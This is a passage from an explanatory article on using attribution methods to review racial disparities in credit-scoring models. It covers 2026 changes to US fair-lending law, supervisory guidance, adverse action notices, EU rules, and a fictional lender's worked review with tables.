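These cases show that reviewers can identify a questionable input in a working lender's process, and that the lender can change it. But nobody knows the true drivers of the gap at Upstart or Earnest, so reviewers can't use these cases to measure how often attribution tools are right.

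The cases are also not a representative sample. Upstart attracted attention because an advocacy group tested its website, and Earnest because a state investigated it. Upstart then allowed unusually close scrutiny, which Relman Colfax suspects many other companies would have refused. If a lender privately relied on a misleading list of drivers and changed the wrong input, the mistake would probably never become public.

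## Using attributions in model review and documentation

In a model review, a lender checks that a model works and complies with the law, both before launch and periodically afterwards. How much an attribution can help depends on the legal question, which changed in the US in July 2026.

### What US law still asks about disparities

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers consumer and business credit, and Regulation B is the CFPB rule that implements it. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", an older name for disparate impact. The CFPB reasons that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but lacks wording about effects, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "unavailable" because of race. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by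 the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counters that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress modelled ECOA on that case.

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked federal courts to strike down the rule. Two non-profits and two companies filed the first suit in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. One of the companies, SolasAI, sells software that finds, explains and reduces bias in credit models. Those four plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump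 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first case, alleges that SolasAI and the other company have already lost work as lenders cut back on fair-lending analysis. An anonymous commenter had told the CFPB to expect little change in banks' compliance programmes, because states and private parties could still sue. It remains unclear how much testing lenders have dropped, because the companies need to show an injury to bring the case and the commenter was only making a prediction. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

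Disparate-impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but NCLC points out that the claims rest on the statute and a 2015 Supreme Court decision. Many states also allow them for other kinds of credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this in a letter, and Maryland added a similar protection to its housing law in May 2026. Federal agencies, by contrast, are pulling back from disparate impact. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August.

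A lender that uses one model for credit cards and home-equity loans could therefore face different tests for the same input. Borrowers can still argue in court that ECOA covers disparate impact, but they would have to persuade the judge to reject the CFPB's reading.

### What bank supervisors ask for

In April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests "interpretability measures" as one way to check that a model's design is sound when evaluating the underlying theory is impractical. It does not name a method or describe how to test one. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to get the model changed. A bank that buys a model should still understand its design and performance,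 even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

A bank could follow this guidance without examining a racial gap, because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Its definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it would probably not have covered Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants without a green card. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on violations of law. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records. The 1997 guidance had an appendix on compliance.

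The OCC followed in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI in general, taken from an executive order. The framework applies to credit decisions, and its components include compliance, testing and documentation (OCC, 2026). But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.

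Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework does not address the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) that the group also faults the framework for omitting the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for AI risks. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision that involves AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would add more than the guarantee. Lenders already have to give reasons, but applicants cannot check whether those reasons match the model.

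### Reasons for refusal

A lender that refuses an applicant or offers worse terms must send an adverse action notice. As FinRegLab (2026) explains, ECOA and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require the notice to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. The 2026 rule left the notice requirements in Regulation B unchanged. The duty comes from the statutes and the regulation, so it applies regardless of what informal guidance the CFPB issues or withdraws.

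Regulation B's official commentary requires the reasons for a scoring system's refusal to be factors the system actually scored. This favours independent filling-in, because conditional filling-in can attribute influence to an input the model doesn't use. The commentary lets a lender compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants, and list the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison. These comparison groups are different choices of reference data, and they can produce different reasons.

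Suppose predicted default, in per cent, is again 2 plus 0.2 times utilisation plus 4 for each late payment, with a cutoff of 15%. The lender refuses an applicant whose predicted default is 20%:

| | Refused applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (%) | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Attribution for utilisation | | 3.0 | 6.0 |
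| Attribution for late payments | | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The late payment is the main reason in the first comparison, and utilisation is the main reason in the second. Both are accurate, but a lender should choose one comparison in advance and use it for every applicant. Neither ranking shows the applicant what would have changed the decision. Without the late payment, the predicted probability of default would be 16%, and the application would still be refused. Reducing utilisation below 45% would have been enough for approval.

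FinRegLab advises lenders to validate an explanation technique in the setting where they plan to use it. For notices, this means checking individual explanations, because a tool stable enough to divide a gap between groups among the model's inputs may still vary too much to choose the reasons in one applicant's letter.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. People also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. None of these duties requires SHAP or any other specific method.

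The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Lenders should check the amended text for the current date.

EU data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator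 or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

Following the court's suggestion means rerunning the model with changed data, which an attribution can't replace. In the refusal example, the lender can answer the customer's question with "utilisation below 45% would have led to approval", but not with "utilisation contributed 6 points". EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination by race and sex in access to services, so European lenders have reason to investigate group gaps as well as individual refusals.

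### From "what carries the gap?" to "what stands in for the group?"

A disparate-impact claimant must identify the practice that produces a disparity, so a list of each input's share of the gap is a natural starting point. Under the new Regulation B, a neutral input is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the input reveals membership in a protected group, whether it has any other use, and why the lender chose it.

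A fictional lender makes unsecured personal loans with a boosted-tree model that has 40 inputs. The average predicted default is 16% for Black applicants and 11% for white ones, a gap of 5 points. A reviewer examines six inputs about card use together, and one input that records the distance from the applicant's home to the nearest branch:

| | Card use | Distance to branch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 5-point score gap | 2.1 | 0.1 |
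| How well it separates the groups (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| AUC lost among Black applicants after retraining without it | 0.010 | 0 |
| AUC lost among white applicants after retraining without it | 0.008 | 0 |

Card use would top a list of drivers ranked by share of the gap, but it is a weak indicator of race and helps predict default within both groups. Branch distance would be near the bottom, so a review that looked only at shares of the gap would miss it, although it is the better candidate for a proxy. Removing branch distance does not reduce the model's accuracy, either because it contains no information about repayment or because other inputs contain the same information.

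The reviewer also has to look for combinations of inputs that together predict race. The reviewer can train a model to predict race from all 40 inputs, or use the equal-treatment test from the second section, which predicts race from the attributions and so focuses on how the credit model uses its inputs. Either method can raise a suspicion, but neither can rule out other explanations for the pattern. For that, the reviewer needs comparisons within each group, like those the monitor made for age at Upstart.

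Evidence of intention comes from design documents, emails and the testimony of the people who chose the input. None of these calculations can establish intention, but the review may become part of the evidence. If the lender reads this table and keeps branch distance without giving a reason, a claimant could argue that it knowingly kept a proxy. The new wording also covers an intention to advantage people, so a lender that changes an input to raise one group's approvals should record its business reasons and get legal advice first.

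### Setting up a review

The fictional lender also operates in states that recognise disparate impact, so it still needs to know what accounts for the gap. The reviewer first stores a copy of the fitted model and chooses the data, 60,000 applications from the first half of 2026. These include refused applicants, because a sample of approved borrowers would leave out the people the disparity affects most. About 20% of the applicants are Black and the rest are white, according to probabilities based on surname and address. The reviewer also records the method for estimating race, because labelling errors affect the measured gap.

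With a cutoff of 15%, the lender approves 54% of Black applicants and 72% of white ones, for an AIR of 0.75. The SMD is 0.50. The reviewer records both, along with the AIR at a few other cutoffs, since the lender may change the cutoff.

The next entry is the question, worded so that a calculation can answer it: which inputs account for the 5-point gap in average predicted default in this fitted model? Explaining the 18-point gap in approvals would require a different calculation.

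The reviewer wants to know how this formula treats people, so the tool uses independent filling-in. It measures shares in percentage points of predicted default probability, not log-odds. It draws 1,000 reference records from all applicants, and the reviewer stores them so that someone else can reproduce the result. The reviewer also records how the model encodes each category and which categories the developers merged, if any, because encoding alone can change an input's rank by several places.

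Before seeing any attributions, the reviewer sorts the 40 inputs into six families of related inputs, so that the shares don't depend on which of several similar inputs the model used. The tool then treats each family as a single input, which can give a different result from adding up separate attributions afterwards. Suppose a model adds 10 points only if an applicant has high utilisation and two identical late-payment flags. If the reference record has none of these, each of the three inputs gets 3.3 points, so the flags get 6.7 together. Treated as one family, the flags get 5. Separate attribution gives late payments a larger share only because the file records them twice.

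### Running the attribution and trying to break it

The reviewer then refits the model 20 times on resampled training data, drawing new reference records each time. The table shows the shares in the lender's actual model and their range over the refits:

| Family | Number of inputs | Share of gap (points) | Range over 20 refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 6 | 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Late payments | 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
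| Length and variety of credit history | 7 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Recent applications for credit | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Income and employment | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Everything else | 15 | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Total | 40 | 5.0 | |

Card use has the largest share in every run, and its lowest value is above the highest value for any other family. The ranges for the next four families overlap, so the reviewer reports their shares but doesn't rank them. In ten further runs on the original model, changing only the reference records, no share moved by more than 0.1 points. Most of the variation therefore comes from fitting the model, and a larger reference sample would not reduce it much.

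Card use is the largest source of the gap across the whole loan book, but not among applications for more than $15,000, which make up a fifth of each group's applications. For these larger loans, income and employment account for 1.6 points and card use for 1.3. For smaller loans, income and employment account for 0.1 points and card use for 2.3.

The reviewer also checks whether neutralising the named family cuts the gap more than neutralising inputs chosen at random. Giving every applicant the same values for the six card-use inputs cuts the gap by 2.0 points. Doing the same with each of 200 random sets of six inputs from the other 34 cuts it by 0.5 points on average, and only 5% of the sets cut it by more than 1.3 points. The random sets also have six inputs because neutralising more inputs tends to remove more of the gap. If many random sets had done as well as card use, the list of drivers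 would have been little help in deciding what to change.

### Changing the model and measuring again

Card use predicts default within both groups, so the lender has a reason to keep it. A less discriminatory alternative may still exist, so the reviewer tests three changes on applications not used to choose them. To make the AIRs comparable, the reviewer sets each model's cutoff to approve 68.4% of all applicants, the current model's approval rate.

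| Model | Score gap (points) | SMD | AIR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.780 |
| Card use neutralised | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.752 |
| Card use deleted, model retrained | 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.771 |
| Best model from a wider search | 3.9 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.774 |

Deleting card use and retraining barely helps, because the retrained model gets much of the same effect from inputs about credit history and recent applications. Neutralising card use raises the AIR to 0.80 but reduces accuracy the most. The wider search tried different combinations of inputs and training settings. Its best model leaves out branch distance and has the same AIR with a much smaller loss of accuracy. It would approve 57% of Black applicants instead of 54%, and slightly fewer white applicants.

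The two models have the same SMD, so they separate the groups equally well. The score gap alone would have favoured neutralising (3.0 against 3.9), because the neutralised model's scores are less spread out. Before recommending the new model, the reviewer also compares the AUC within each group, in case the overall AUC hides a loss of accuracy for Black applicants.

### A sample record

The reviewer's entry for this finding could look like this:

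| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Personal-loan model, version 3, with 40 inputs; 60,000 applications from January to June 2026, including refusals |
| Group labels | Black and white applicants, weighted by probabilities from surname and address; error rate unknown |
| Disparity | Average predicted default 16% and 11%; SMD 0.50; AIR 0.75 at a 15% cutoff |
| Question | Which families of inputs account for the score gap in this fitted model? |
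| Method | Shapley values for six families, in points of predicted default; independent filling-in from 1,000 stored applications |
| Finding | Card use accounts for 2.1 of the 5.0 points (1.7 to 2.5 over 20 refits), the largest share; for loans above $15,000, income and employment have the largest share |
| Check | Neutralising card use cuts the gap by 2.0 points; random sets of six inputs cut it by 0.5 on average |
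| Possible proxy | Distance to branch separates the groups (0.70) and adds no accuracy within either; nobody could document a reason for using it |
| Recommendation | Adopt the alternative model without branch distance: AIR 0.80, AUC 0.774, down from 0.780 |
| Not established | Why card use differs between the groups; whether default records contain past discrimination; whether other combinations of inputs act as proxies; the effect of any change not tested here |
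| Absent from the model | Rent payments, which might help applicants with short credit files; test before the next review |

The last row is there because an attribution can't draw attention to an input that the model lacks.

A later reader could take a shorter finding, such as "Card use drives the racial gap", to mean that card use is a proxy for race or that deleting it would close the gap, and both would be wrong in this case. The record also lets someone outside the development team repeat and challenge the calculation, which a chart of the top ten inputs would not.

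### Models that people can read directly

A lender could avoid some of this work by choosing a model whose formula people can read. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known case for this in 2019. She argued that an explanation of a complicated model can misdescribe it, and that for data with meaningful inputs, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate. One option is a traditional scorecard. Another is an additive model, which draws a curve for each input and adds up the results:

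log-odds of default = constant + f₁(utilisation) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(income) + …

An analyst can print every curve and see what the model does with each input. Utilisation's share of a gap in log-odds is the difference between the two groups' average values of f₁. That share doesn't depend on the reference data, and calculating it involves no random sampling of input sets. The lender can also require that the curve for utilisation never falls, which rules out models that give people better scores for borrowing up to their limits.

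The simpler structure blocks some proxies too. An additive model can't use the combination of store card and old credit file described in the first section, although it can still add up many weak signals of group membership. Reviewers can also spot a questionable input more easily, as with Earnest's scorecard.

Correlated inputs make it unclear which input drives a score, even in a model this simple. With the two identical utilisation records from the third section, one version of an additive model might use only the first record and another might average the two, so readers would name different drivers for the same scores. Caraker and colleagues' impossibility result covers rankings of interchangeable inputs in any model, however simple. Developers can force the model to keep only one of the two records, which makes it easier to read, but the choice between them may be arbitrary.

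A readable weight can also mislead, like the weight on the cost-of-living index in the earlier example. The FCA experiment found that seeing the whole formula doesn't necessarily make people better at critiquing it. A simple model isn't necessarily fairer, since the logistic regression that Blattner and Spiess built had about the same SMD as their neural network.

The advantage of an interpretable model is certainty about what its formula does, and a lender should use one if it loses little or no accuracy by doing so. In the fictional review, an additive model would have made the ten runs with new reference records unnecessary. The reviewer would still have needed to refit the model, group related inputs into families and run the test that flagged branch distance.
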